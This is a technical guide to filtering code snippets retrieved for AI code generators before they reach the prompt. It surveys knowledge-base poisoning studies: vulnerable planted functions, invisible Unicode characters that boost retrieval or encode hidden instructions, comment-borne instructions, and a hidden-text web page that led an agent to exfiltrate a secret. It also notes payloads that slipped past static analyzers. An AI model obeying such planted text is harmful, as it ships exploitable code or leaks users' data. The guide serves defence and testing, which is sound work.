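# Scanning retrieved code for security problems before a code generator uses it

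## How retrieved code reaches the model and what can be wrong with it

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a language model generates code from a prompt that includes code or documentation looked up for the request. This material comes from a knowledge base, a searchable collection that may hold a company's own repositories, open-source projects, library manuals or saved web pages. Programmers use the method because a model's training data go out of date and don't include private code, and a relevant example in the prompt partly makes up for this. However, the method also gives anyone who can write to the knowledge base some influence over the generated code. Almost anyone can publish a public repository, and honest contributors publish flawed code too. A snippet filter is any check that decides whether a retrieved piece of code, called a snippet, may enter the model's prompt.

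### One request, from query to code

Suppose a developer asks for a Java function that lets an administrator download a log file by name. The system prepared its knowledge base long before this request. As *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes, software splits the knowledge base into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. For code, a chunk is usually one function or one documentation example.

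The request then goes to the retriever, the component that ranks entries of the knowledge base by their relevance. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, lists several designs. A sparse retriever such as BM25 scores an entry by the words it shares with the request. A dense retriever represents both the request and the entries as vectors and picks the entries whose vectors are nearest to the request's, so it can match "download a log" to a function called `fetchJournal` though they share no words. Many systems combine the two, and many also add a re-ranker, a slower model that scores each candidate together with the request and keeps the best few. The system adds these to a prompt with the request, and the model writes the function. A coding agent searches a repository with its own tools and repeats this process many times in one task,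 but the code it finds enters the prompt in much the same way.

Suppose the top snippet is itself a log-download function. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) includes two versions of one. In the safe version, a function called `securityCheck` confines the file name to the log folder before the program opens the file. The unsafe version instead calls `filename.trim()`, which only strips spaces from the ends of the name. Both versions serve log files correctly, but with the unsafe one, a visitor who asks for `../../etc/passwd` may get a file from elsewhere on the server. This weakness is called path traversal and is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of software weakness types. The route from the visitor's file name to the file-opening call, with nothing on the way to make the name safe, is called a taint path. A model that closely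 imitates the unsafe snippet will reproduce this path.

### What a filter may have to catch

The `trim()` version could be an accident by someone who forgot the check or didn't know it was necessary. Such accidents are common enough that retrieval will find them without an attacker's help. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 145 coding tasks built from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In 74 of the tasks, the repository also contained insecure code of the same kind that a model could imitate.

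Retrieved code with a security flaw may be a careless programmer's mistake or a poisoned snippet, which an attacker planted to make the generated code unsafe. The two may be identical line by line, but the attacker chooses the task, the weakness and the wording. According to Mu and colleagues, planted text must resemble the request closely enough to rank among the top results, and it must change the output once it is in the prompt. Unlike a careless programmer, an attacker tries to meet both conditions and can test the code against popular scanners for free before publishing it.

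A retrieved snippet whose own logic is flawless can still import a package that an attacker controls. *ImportSnare* (2025) demonstrates this attack with planted documentation. The malicious code is in a registry, a public index such as PyPI or npm from which developers install packages, so reading the snippet alone will not reveal it.

Finally, the code may be sound while the text around it steers the model toward insecure code. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) put insecure instructions into ordinary-looking code comments and gave the files to ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Between 77.4 and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7 to 5.1% on ordinary coding tasks. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap but seem unlikely to explain most of it.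 The paper did not measure the effect on closed commercial models. It does give one example from July 2026 in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a plain request to let user input set administrative attributes, then wrote the same code when the request appeared in a TODO comment.

Planted text can also steer the model toward something other than a vulnerability. *DRAINCODE* (2026) describes snippets that make the model's output longer, which raises its energy use. A static analyzer, a program that looks for flaws in code without running it, will usually find nothing to report in these snippets or in text that steers the model toward a vulnerability.

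### What one planted function does

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct measurement of vulnerable code in a knowledge base. The study used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities. Each function had a vulnerable version, a repaired version and a description that served as the request. The repaired versions made up the clean knowledge base.

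To imitate an attacker who can guess what developers will ask for, Lin and colleagues used a separate embedding model to find the vulnerable functions closest to each request, and added between one and nine of them. Four models then wrote the code, with a single retrieved example in the prompt. The dense retriever used the embedding model jina-embeddings-v3, and the sparse retriever was BM25. Another language model judged whether each output was vulnerable. Lin and colleagues checked a sample of its judgments by hand and found an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.84, depending on the programming language.

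| | Dense, none planted | Dense, one planted | BM25, none planted | BM25, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vulnerable output | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B, vulnerable output | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| CodeLlama-13B, vulnerable output | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, vulnerable output | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Share of retrieved code that was vulnerable | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

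The abstract reports that a single poisoned example compromises up to 48% of the generated code. That figure is for CodeLlama, and 29% of its code was already vulnerable with nothing planted. The planted function added the other 19 percentage points, a large effect for one entry among more than twelve thousand. Planting eight more functions raised CodeLlama's rate only to 53%. The output's similarity to the reference solution also hardly changed, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything. For judging a filter, the results with nothing planted matter as much as the others. Removing every planted function would still leave GPT-4o at 26%, because the rest of the flaws come from the model.

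The last row of the table explains most of the difference between the retrievers. With one example per prompt, the dense retriever's 0.38 means that the planted function took the only place in 38% of requests, compared with 5% under BM25. Lin and colleagues point out that their simulated attacker chose functions by embedding similarity, which is also how the dense retriever ranks them, while BM25 ranks them by shared words. But BM25 was also much worse at finding the right function, which it put first for 14% of requests, against 79% for the dense retriever. The similarity of GPT-4o's code to the reference solution was 0.18 with BM25 and 0.75 with the dense retriever, so switching to BM25 as a defence would lose most of the benefit of retrieval.

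A few snippets aimed at requests the attacker can guess do more damage than thousands of general ones, and they are far less conspicuous. Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker who cannot guess the requests by planting vulnerable functions that resembled typical entries across the whole knowledge base. With the dense retriever, planting at a rate of 20% raised the vulnerable share of GPT-4o's output from 0.26 to 0.32. To get planted code into 35% of the prompts, the attacker needed a rate of 80%, or 9,642 functions.

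Closely matching examples carried the most risk. Across the four models, the share of vulnerable output was 0.28 when the retrieved example was less than 20% similar to the request, 0.42 when it was 60 to 80% similar, and 0.53 when it was more than 80% similar. The paper attributes this to models copying close matches more faithfully, flaws included. But part of the rise occurred because vulnerable functions made up 8% of the retrieved code in the lowest band and 42% in the highest, so the comparison does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of retrieving more vulnerable code. Either way, the closest match needs the strictest check, although losing it would also hurt the developer most.

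The share of vulnerable outputs also varied with the type of weakness. When the retriever returned vulnerable code, 69% of outputs were vulnerable in cases of path traversal, the weakness in the log-download example. The share was 79% for cross-site request forgery, where a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request, and 36% for unrestricted file upload.

Some of the design favours the attacker. The knowledge base held a near-perfect answer to every request, and the attacker's pool held a vulnerable version of that answer, whereas matches in a real collection will often be looser. The judge looked for the flaws associated with the request and also for those of any vulnerable example the retriever had returned, so it checked poisoned runs against a longer list. The small BM25 differences are probably close to noise, because CodeLlama's share of vulnerable code rose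 by six points although planted code reached only about 5% of its prompts.

### Whether current models still copy

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023, and better models might ignore a bad example. In the closest newer test on the same corpus, Gadey and colleagues' attack succeeded in 80 to 93% of cases on three small models (up to 16 billion parameters), including Qwen 3.5 9B. The best evidence for large models concerns accidental flaws.

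In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. In 96 tasks that called for a new web backend, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4% compared with having no neighbouring applications. The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw. Results in that experiment differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surrounding code. The agents tested there included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Warnings in the prompt reduced the copying of insecure code but did not end it.

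When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. A model can therefore copy a flaw that it is able to spot, which is some reason to make the check a separate step. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate poisoning, but they expect it to work through the same mechanism.

Yu and colleagues measured a smaller effect with a stricter test. They ran a working exploit against each piece of generated code instead of asking a judge. Across six models, including GPT-5.4, inserting one insecure example into the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even when the prompt also included the project's proper safeguard. Removing the safeguard lowered the share of secure code by up to 8.1 points.

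In one of their cases, the task was to write the part of an image library that reads a GIF file's dimensions, and the request didn't mention a width of zero. With four kinds of retrieved context that lacked a check for zero, GPT-5.4 wrote exploitable code in every run. With a fifth, which happened to include the check from the library's reader for another image format, it copied the check and wrote secure code every time. A filter that removes good snippets can therefore make the generated code less safe as well as less useful.

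In contrast to Yu and colleagues, *SoK* (2025) found no statistically significant increase in flaws when models were given vulnerable code. In its experiment, six models received either the vulnerable or the repaired version of a function as an example, using 200 vulnerable functions of 75 CWE types. The vulnerable versions increased the reproduction of flaws by 1.0 to 5.5%, and the repaired versions did not help. But 200 functions are few for detecting an effect of about the size Yu and colleagues found, so the two results may not conflict.

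On balance, current models still copy insecure code, and how much they copy depends heavily on how closely the example fits the task. None of these studies repeats Lin and colleagues' poisoning experiment on a frontier model, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.42 is best read as a result for GPT-4o in a setting that favored the attacker.

### How to score a filter

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 snippets, 100 are bad, and a filter flags 80 of the bad ones and 90 of the 900 good ones. The filter's recall, the share of bad snippets it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Its false positive rate, the share of good snippets it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 0.10. Its precision, the share of flagged snippets that are bad, is 80 out of 170, or 0.47.

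Precision depends on how much of the code is bad. If only 10 of the 1,000 snippets were bad, the same filter would flag about 8 of them along with 99 good ones, and precision would drop to 0.07 with recall and false positive rate unchanged. Precision measured on a test set that is half vulnerable code is therefore a poor predictor of precision on a knowledge base that is mostly clean.

Attack success rate describes the whole system. It is the share of targeted requests for which the generated code contains what the attacker wanted. Suppose 100 requests each retrieve a planted snippet and 60 of the outputs contain the intended flaw, a rate of 0.60. If a filter catches 80 of the planted snippets, the remaining 20 would produce 12 flawed outputs at the same rate. The measured rate would be higher than 0.12, however, because models also write such flaws without seeing planted code. Gadey and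 colleagues found the target weakness in 25 of 85 outputs when CodeLlama received only clean examples. At that rate, the 80 cleaned requests would add about 24 flawed outputs, raising the measured rate to about 0.36.

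## Deciding where to scan, preparing the snippet and handling a hit

An ingestion scan checks an entry when someone adds it to the knowledge base. A query-time scan checks the few snippets retrieved for a request before they reach the model. An output scan checks the generated code, so it can't keep a snippet out of the prompt, but it can still keep a flaw out of the product. Which of these scans a team needs depends mostly on where its retrieved material comes from.

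### The three positions

A scan at ingestion can run the longest because no developer is waiting for it. An analyzer can load a whole repository and follow a file name from one function to the next. Scanning at this stage also covers the route by which many planted snippets arrive. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a function in a public repository or dataset and never touches the victim's system afterwards. The attack takes effect only if the victim ingests that source and a later request retrieves the function. In *DRAINCODE*, the attacker publishes a poisoned corpus on a platform such as Hugging Face, and victims use it as their knowledge base. A team that downloads such a corpus can scan all of it before the first request.

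However, nobody knows at ingestion what developers will use the code for. A function that passes its argument to a shell may be harmless in an internal build script and dangerous in a web application. The scan also misses anything the system never stores, such as web pages that a coding agent finds and reads during a task. The owner of a page can change it at any time.

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave an agent access to a company knowledge base and a tool for fetching web pages, then asked it to summarize a blog post. White text on a white background instructed the agent to look up a secret in the knowledge base and send it to an outside server inside a web address. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% on some models to 72.4% on Grok 4. These results are weak evidence about current products, because the models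 date from 2025 or earlier and had no protection beyond their own training. But an output scan would not have stopped any of the successful attacks, because the agent sent the secret before there was any output to check.

A query-time scan covers both stored and live material, and it can take the request into account. If the system has a re-ranker, scanning after it leaves the fewest snippets to check. With 20 candidates and three places in the prompt, for example, the scan checks three snippets. If it rejects one, the system must take a replacement from the ranked list and scan that too. The developer waits through all of this, so slow analyzers are a poor fit unless their results are already cached.

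An output scan can catch flaws of any origin, including those the model would have written without the retrieved code. It also examines the code that will run, in the project where it will run. However, it doesn't show which snippet a flaw came from. If the system only deletes the bad output, the planted entry stays in the knowledge base and the next request retrieves it again. Logging the snippets in each prompt largely solves this problem, because the log shows which entries repeatedly precede flagged outputs and are worth inspecting.

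Some planted code also gets past output scans. In *RAG-Pull*, Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli (2025) planted a Java payload that downloads a shell script from a remote server and runs it. FindSecBugs, a static analyzer for Java, reported no security bugs even when the model had copied the payload verbatim.

It makes sense for most teams to run a thorough scan at ingestion, a fast scan at query time that also covers anything retrieved live, and a scan of the output before anyone merges the code. These scans should use different checks, because an analyzer with no rule for a payload will miss it in both the snippet and the output. If two independent checks each catch 80% of bad snippets, together they let 4% through, while running the same check twice still lets about 20% through.

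### Keeping and renewing scan results

A thorough scan is practical at query time if its result is already stored. Systems usually store each result under a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any byte of the file changes. When the same file comes up again, the system looks up the result instead of repeating the scan. An attacker gains nothing by adding a space to a rejected file, because the new hash triggers a new scan. The same edit would get the file past a blocklist of known bad hashes.

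A stored result can go out of date even if the file hasn't changed, for example when the analyzer's maker adds a rule. The stored record should therefore include the versions of the analyzer, its rules and the preparation steps described below. After an update, the system rescans the entries in the affected language, starting with the ones developers retrieve most often. The system needs to hash live pages again at every visit.

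If someone removes a check from a helper in another file, the hash of the function that calls it stays the same, so the record should list the hashes of all files the analyzer followed. Results from a package registry need an expiry date because a package can suddenly change owners. When a rescan flags an entry that has been in use for months, reviewers can use the prompt log to find the generated code they should examine again.

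### Hidden characters and retrieval

Preparation should start with the snippet's characters, because hidden ones can disrupt every later step, including retrieval. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, contains several kinds that cause trouble. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. Direction-changing characters display text in a different order from its order in the file, so a reviewer and a compiler may read different programs. Homoglyphs are characters that look like others, such as the Cyrillic letter that is visually identical to a Latin "a".

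Stambolic and colleagues raised the similarity between planted code and a request by inserting invisible characters, drawn from a set of 382, into the request, the planted snippet, or both. When they altered only one, an automated search tried different characters and positions and kept those that raised the similarity score. When they altered both, they needed no search, because inserting the same invisible character at every other position gave the two texts similar embeddings. The planted code was the download-and-run payload in a Java and a Python version, and the model Codestral-22B wrote the final code.

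| Hidden characters in | Java: planted snippet ranked first | Java: payload in output, one snippet in prompt | Java: payload in output, five snippets | Python: planted snippet ranked first | Python: payload in output, one snippet | Python: payload in output, five snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 99.6% | 62.8% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Planted snippet only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
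| Both | 100% | 83.7% | 8.8% | 100% | 98.4% | 48.8% |

Hidden characters achieved almost nothing for an attacker who can only write to the knowledge base (middle row). The planted Python snippet reached the top five for 17% of requests, but the model rarely copied it. The attack becomes strong when the request contains hidden characters too, which could happen if a developer pastes in a prompt from a prompt-writing website that the attacker controls. A filter that cleans only the snippets would miss the hidden characters in the request.

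A smaller change was enough when the planted code already suited the task. Stambolic and colleagues tested an embedding model on pairs of safe and vulnerable versions of the same Java function. The model placed the safe version closer to a clean request in about 80% of cases, but when the request contained two or three hidden characters, it placed the vulnerable version closer in most cases.

These results come from a single embedding model, and the attack depends on a tokenizer (the component that splits text into units for the model) that keeps invisible characters, which not all do. *BullyRAG*, a set of conference slides by Huang, Yang and Chen on attacks against retrieval, reports similarity scores for five embedding models before and after adding zero-width spaces to a text. The score fell from 73 to 21 for one model and from 61 to 53 for another, and it didn't change for GTE-Small.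 Stray hidden characters can therefore also lower the ranking of an honest entry.

The filter has to remove invisible characters before the system computes a text's vector. If it removes them only when the text is added to the prompt, the model receives clean text, but the retriever has already chosen that text based on the altered version. Stambolic and colleagues call removing invisible characters an effective defence. They did not measure it, though it should undo the attack almost by definition.

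### Hidden characters as instructions

Hidden characters can also spell out text for the model to read. Unicode's tag characters are invisible copies of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, and zero-width characters can encode letters in binary. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) hid instructions to give a different answer inside trivia questions and graded 8,308 outputs from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. When the prompt gave no hint of hidden text, the models followed the hidden instructions in at most 1.1% of cases without tools and in 0 to 11% with a tool for running Python code. When the prompt explained the encoding and the model had the tool, the most susceptible combinations followed them in 98 to 100% of cases.

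The low numbers are more relevant to a planted snippet, because the attacker can't write the system prompt. The attacker could put the explanation in a visible comment instead, and coding agents generally have a tool for running code. But Graves did not test hints in retrieved text, so it is uncertain how well that would work.

Earlier work on code is harder to interpret. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, altered JavaScript solutions with hidden or look-alike characters and asked three GPT models whether the code matched its description. GPT-4o was right about all the clean code and almost none of the altered code, even at the mildest setting. Wen and colleagues suspect a built-in safeguard caused this, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the model noticed the tampering or was confused. For some alterations, "no" was arguably the right answer,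 since the altered code would no longer run.

A team that relies on a commercial coding assistant can test whether the assistant removes such characters. The team can put harmless tag characters in a scratch repository and, if the product allows it, log what the assistant sends to the model. The model's reply is weaker evidence, because hidden text may reach the model without affecting its reply.

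### Cleaning without breaking the code

Most of the damage from hidden characters can be undone. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that in tests on prose, removing zero-width characters restored 97% of the attacked documents byte for byte. The rest differed because the cleaning also applied NFKC, a Unicode procedure that replaces variant forms of a character with the ordinary one, and this changed some of the original characters. For look-alike letters, the study used a table of 47 pairs.

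Applying NFKC is riskier for code than for prose. It turns a superscript 2 into a plain 2, which is harmless in a comment but changes what the program does if the character is inside a string. Skipping NFKC is also risky, because Python applies it to names when it reads a program. A call to `eval` written in full-width letters therefore still runs, but a rule that searches for the ordinary spelling misses it.

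*Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning scanned books. The pipeline applies NFC, a mild procedure that only unifies different encodings of the same character, to the text it stores. It uses the stronger NFKC only internally, to compare passages. A code filter can likewise scan a strongly normalized copy and give the model a mildly normalized one. It should then compare the two copies, because otherwise it may approve a text that differs from the one the model receives. A difference in names or keywords is a reason to flag the snippet.

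Deleting every invisible character would also do harm. According to Graves, joiners, a kind of zero-width character, are necessary in several Indian scripts and many emoji. A workable rule for code is to delete invisible characters from names and keywords, and to allow joiners in strings and comments only where the neighbouring characters need them. Strings and comments can't be entirely exempt, since Stambolic and colleagues hid characters there too. A long run of hidden characters is suspicious in itself, because ordinary text doesn't require one. Graves needed 96 of them to encode the 12 characters of "Reply VIOLET". Direction-changing characters are rare enough in code that a filter can flag them wherever the surrounding text isn't in a right-to-left script such as Arabic or Hebrew.

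None of this exposes text in an encoding such as Base64, which writes data as ordinary letters and digits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that an input scanner for payment agents detected look-alikes, zero-width characters and instructions in HTML comments, but missed Base64 and URL encoding. The paper suggests decoding the text, scanning the result and repeating until nothing changes, although it did not test this on nested encodings. Code contains plenty of harmless Base64, such as small images, so the filter should decode it only for the scan and leave the snippet unchanged.

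### From file to scannable function

Next, the system has to identify the language, because an analyzer with Java rules will find nothing in a Python file. The file extension usually identifies it. Documentation pages are harder because one page may mix Python, shell commands and configuration, so each block needs its own label. If the page doesn't provide labels, the system can try several parsers on each block and choose the language whose parser reports the fewest errors. If no parser works, the filter should record the snippet as unchecked, because many pipelines treat an empty report as a pass and an attacker can exploit that with a file the analyzer can't read.

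The system then splits the file into segments, preferably at function boundaries. *ImportSnare* splits documents into segments of length 1,024, regardless of where functions end. In the log-download example, this could put the call to `securityCheck` in one segment and the call that opens the file in the next. The second segment would look vulnerable although the function is safe, and a model that received only that segment might copy it without the check.

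Small pieces do have an advantage when a language model does the checking. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* describes an experiment with 18,400 model calls that varied the size of the scripts under review, among other things. According to SecurityBrief, detection was close to 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes and 12 to 18% for those over 3 megabytes. Almost any single function is far smaller than 500 kilobytes, so this is a reason to avoid giving a model whole bundles, but not a reason to prefer any particular size of piece.

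A static analyzer benefits more from context. At ingestion, it can scan the whole project. The system then uses each finding's line numbers to assign it to a function, and the findings stay with that function when a request retrieves it on its own.

Comments need separate treatment because they can mislead the check. In some analyzers, a comment can switch off a warning, as `# nosec` does in Bandit, a static analyzer for Python. False claims of safety in comments can also mislead language models. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that removing comments whose claims the visible code can't confirm protected LLM-based detectors far better than instructing the detectors to distrust comments. The filter can replace comments with blank space, which preserves line numbers, and scan the remaining code. It can then check the comments for instructions to the model, like those Munir and colleagues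 planted.

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024) discusses a defence that also removes all comments from the code given to the generating model, but suggests that this would probably make the generated code worse, since models rely on comments to understand what code is for. Removing only the suspicious comments loses less of this information. In Python, the filter has to cover docstrings too, which a simple comment remover misses because they are technically strings.

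Finally, some analyzers need code that compiles, and a lone function rarely does. Stubs, minimal stand-ins for missing classes, imports and functions, can fill the gaps, but writing them means guessing what the missing code does. For example, a snippet might call `securityCheck` on a file name without including the function's body. If the stub returns the file name unchanged, the analyzer will report a path traversal even when the real function makes the code safe. If the stub counts as a proper safeguard, an attacker can pass the scan by giving a useless function that name. It is better to fetch the real body from the knowledge base and, if it isn't there, to mark the result as uncertain. The stubs should never reach the model.

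### What to do after a hit

A filter first needs a threshold for what counts as a hit. Many teams ignore low-severity findings because there are so many of them. But in Stambolic and colleagues' Python test, Bandit rated generated code that downloaded and ran a remote script as low severity. A filter that blocked only medium- and high-severity findings would probably have admitted a retrieved snippet containing the same payload. Severity ratings help developers decide what to fix first, so a filter should have its own list of operations to always block.

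The simplest response to a hit is to drop the snippet. This usually does little harm if several other snippets remain. If the dropped snippet was the only good match, the model no longer sees how the project does things, which may include a safeguard, as in Yu and colleagues' GIF example.

Replacing a flagged snippet with the next result from the ranked list keeps the prompt full, but how safe this is depends on how many snippets the attacker has planted. Gadey and colleagues' attacker planted at most one function per task, so the next result would normally not have been planted. Lin and colleagues' attacker planted up to nine close matches, so the replacement could easily have been another of them. The system should scan every replacement in the same way and stop taking replacements once the results no longer fit the request.

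Putting several snippets in the prompt also limits the damage from one that the filter misses, but not reliably. In the table above, the Java payload's success rate fell from 83.7% with one snippet in the prompt to 8.8% with five, but that payload was unrelated to most of the requests. Stambolic and colleagues tested four snippets with more specific weaknesses. With hidden characters on both sides, these succeeded 43 to 68% of the time with one snippet in the prompt and 31 to 55% with five.

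Repairing a flagged snippet keeps it available as an example. In the log-download function, someone could replace `trim()` with the original folder check. Repair makes most sense at ingestion, where a developer can test and review the change once and the cache keeps the result. At query time, a model would have to read the planted text to make the repair, and the repaired version would need another scan. The benefit is also uncertain, because repaired examples did not make the output safer in the experiment in *SoK*.

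Another option is to pass the snippet on with a warning. The closest method with measured results is CodeGuarder, from *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), which leaves retrieved code in the prompt and adds security advice relevant to the task. Gadey and colleagues' attack succeeded in 80 to 93% of cases without CodeGuarder and in 40 to 71% with it. A warning that names the dangerous line might do better than general advice, but these results are too weak to justify passing on a snippet that is probably malicious. A warning is more suitable when the finding is doubtful and the snippet is valuable.

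The filter can also send flagged code to a person for approval. This works best when a separate reviewer goes through a queue of flagged entries before they join the knowledge base, because a developer who gets the same question many times a day will soon approve without reading. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that approval dialogs show nothing where tag characters stand, although the model receives them. The reviewer should therefore see hidden characters as visible codes.

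The choice among these options should depend on the likely cause of the flaw. Hidden instructions, look-alike letters in function names or a payload that fetches remote code suggest an attacker. In that case the system should drop the snippet and hold back everything else from the same source until someone has reviewed it. If the flaw is an ordinary mistake in a company's own repository, the system could replace the snippet now and leave the repair for later.

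When the filter flags every result, the cause may be a faulty rule, a team that has made the same mistake everywhere, or an attacker who has planted several entries for one task. The system can't distinguish these causes while a developer waits, so it should report the case to whoever maintains the knowledge base. Generating the code with no retrieved examples isn't a safe default, because in Stambolic and colleagues' tests, Codestral generally produced more flaws without retrieval than with clean retrieved code. If the system does so anyway, it should tell the developer that it found no usable example and run the output scan at its strictest setting. For code that handles passwords, payments or files named by a user, the system can reasonably refuse until a person has chosen an example.

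## Running static analyzers on snippets

A static analyzer is usually the security check that takes the least compute for a snippet, because it calls no model and gives the same answer every time. Its pattern rules look for dangerous code patterns, such as a call to a particular function, while its taint rules follow data through the program and report a taint path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. Pattern rules can often work with the snippet alone, but taint rules may need much of the surrounding project, which usually isn't retrieved with the snippet.

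### How Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL read code

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes how three widely used analyzers differ. Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree, which records its statements, calls and arguments, and runs a set of small checks over the tree. A typical check looks for `yaml.load()`, which reads a configuration file and may run code hidden in it. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) uses replacing this call with `yaml.safe_load()` as an example of a simple security guideline. A rule can enforce the guideline just by finding the call. However, Bandit needs valid Python. It can't build a tree from a documentation example that still has the `>>>` prompt at the start of each line, so it reports no findings.

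Semgrep covers many languages, and its rules look like the code they match. The pattern `subprocess.run(..., shell=True, ...)` finds every `subprocess.run` call that passes a command to the system shell, whatever its other arguments are. Semgrep can scan a single file without the rest of the project. *DeVAIC*, a 2024 paper that presents a similar tool for Python, lists the ability to analyze incomplete code as an advantage of pattern matching.

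CodeQL converts source code into a database that includes data-flow graphs and runs queries on it (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). A query can follow a value across functions and files. For compiled languages, CodeQL normally creates the database while the project compiles, so it needs the project's dependencies and build files. When *LLM-CSEC* (2025) scanned generated C and C++ code, CodeQL could analyze only the files that compiled. Python needs no build, but CodeQL still can't follow a call into missing code.

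A taint rule consists mainly of lists. Gadey and colleagues describe three of the roles code can play: a source, where untrusted data enters; a passthrough, which changes the data without making it safe; and a sink, where the data can do harm. The rule also needs a list of sanitizers, which make the data safe. It reports any route from a source to a sink that doesn't go through a sanitizer. A missing sanitizer therefore causes false alarms, and a missing source or sink causes the rule to overlook real flaws. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which even mature taint analyzers made both kinds of error because their lists were fixed.

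### A C flaw that a simple pattern finds

Gadey and colleagues' C example writes a line of user text to a log. The safe version builds the line with `snprintf`, which writes no more than the buffer size it is given, while the unsafe version uses `sprintf`, which has no such limit. The buffer holds 256 bytes, and the fixed text "User input: " and the terminating null byte take up 13 of them, so an input of 244 bytes or more causes a buffer overflow (CWE-120), writing into neighbouring memory.

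A rule that flags every call to `sprintf` would report the unsafe version and pass the safe one. The same kind of rule works for `gets`, another C function that writes without checking the size of its destination. But the `sprintf` rule doesn't check sizes either, so it would also flag a harmless call that prints one digit into a large buffer, and it would pass an `snprintf` call that gives the size as 1,024 when the buffer holds 256.

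A strict rule set may flag safe code too. The Clang analyzer has an optional check that warns about `snprintf` as well as `sprintf`, because a later C standard defines a variant with additional checks. A filter with this check enabled would reject a good example that uses `snprintf`.

A taint rule would probably flag neither version if the analyzer had only the function. The text arrives as an ordinary parameter, and nothing in the function shows that a user supplied it. The parameter's name, `user_input`, is a strong hint to a human reader, but most taint rules ignore names. With the whole project available, the analyzer could find a caller that reads the text from the network and trace the text from there through the function.

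### A Java flaw that depends on knowing the sanitizer

The log-download function from the opening example is harder to analyze. The safe version passes the file name through `securityCheck` before opening the file, and the unsafe version passes it through `trim()`. Both have the same sink and almost the same structure. Here the source is visible inside the function, because the annotation `@RequestParam` marks the file name as part of a web request. The result depends on how the rule treats the call to `securityCheck` or `trim()`. The outcomes below are inferred from how such rules work, not results from running the tools.

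| Rule | Safe version, with `securityCheck` | Unsafe version, with `trim()` |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: a file opened with a path that isn't a constant | Flagged | Flagged |
| Taint: unknown functions pass untrusted data on | Flagged | Flagged |
| Taint: unknown functions stop the trace, `trim()` is a listed passthrough | Passed | Flagged |
| Taint: unknown functions stop the trace, `trim()` isn't listed | Passed | Passed |
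| Taint: `securityCheck` is a listed sanitizer, `trim()` a listed passthrough | Passed | Flagged |

The first two rules can't distinguish between the two versions, so a filter that used them would keep the path traversal out of the prompt but also remove the example that the developer should copy. The third rule classifies both versions correctly, but only by luck, because it would also accept a useless function with any other unfamiliar name. Only the last rule gives the right answers for the right reason, and someone has to add `securityCheck` to its list first.

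An analyzer that can read the body of `securityCheck` may not need the list, but it still has to recognize the code inside as a proper check. Analyzers often fail to do this in real projects. *Memoir* (2026) reports that more than 30% of CodeQL's cross-site scripting alerts in a set of Java projects were false alarms from a single pattern, in which web frameworks such as Spring and Thymeleaf made the output safe by escaping it automatically and CodeQL failed to detect this.

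### Functions without their project

Lin and colleagues decided against using static analyzers to judge the functions their models generated, because standalone functions lack context and are hard to compile. Retrieved functions have the same problems.

Without a snippet's callers, the analyzer can't determine whether a parameter comes from untrusted input or from a constant elsewhere in the program, or whether a caller has already checked it. Without the imports and type definitions, it may be unable to determine whether `db.execute(query)` runs an SQL command or starts a job in a queue. It also needs the import to identify `@RequestParam` as a Spring annotation. Without the build files, CodeQL may be unable to create a database for a compiled language.

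A function-level scan can miss flaws whose taint paths cross function calls. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 flaws that CodeQL found in real Java projects and experts confirmed. An analyzer that saw only the flawed function could have traced the whole taint path in 35.2% of them. In 21%, the path crossed more than three function calls, and the longest path crossed 34. More than half of the flaws were log injection, where users can write false entries into a log, so these shares may differ for other weaknesses.

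Scanning the whole project at ingestion avoids this loss for repository code, but forum answers and documentation examples have no surrounding project to scan. Pattern rules and taint tracing within one function are the realistic options for them.

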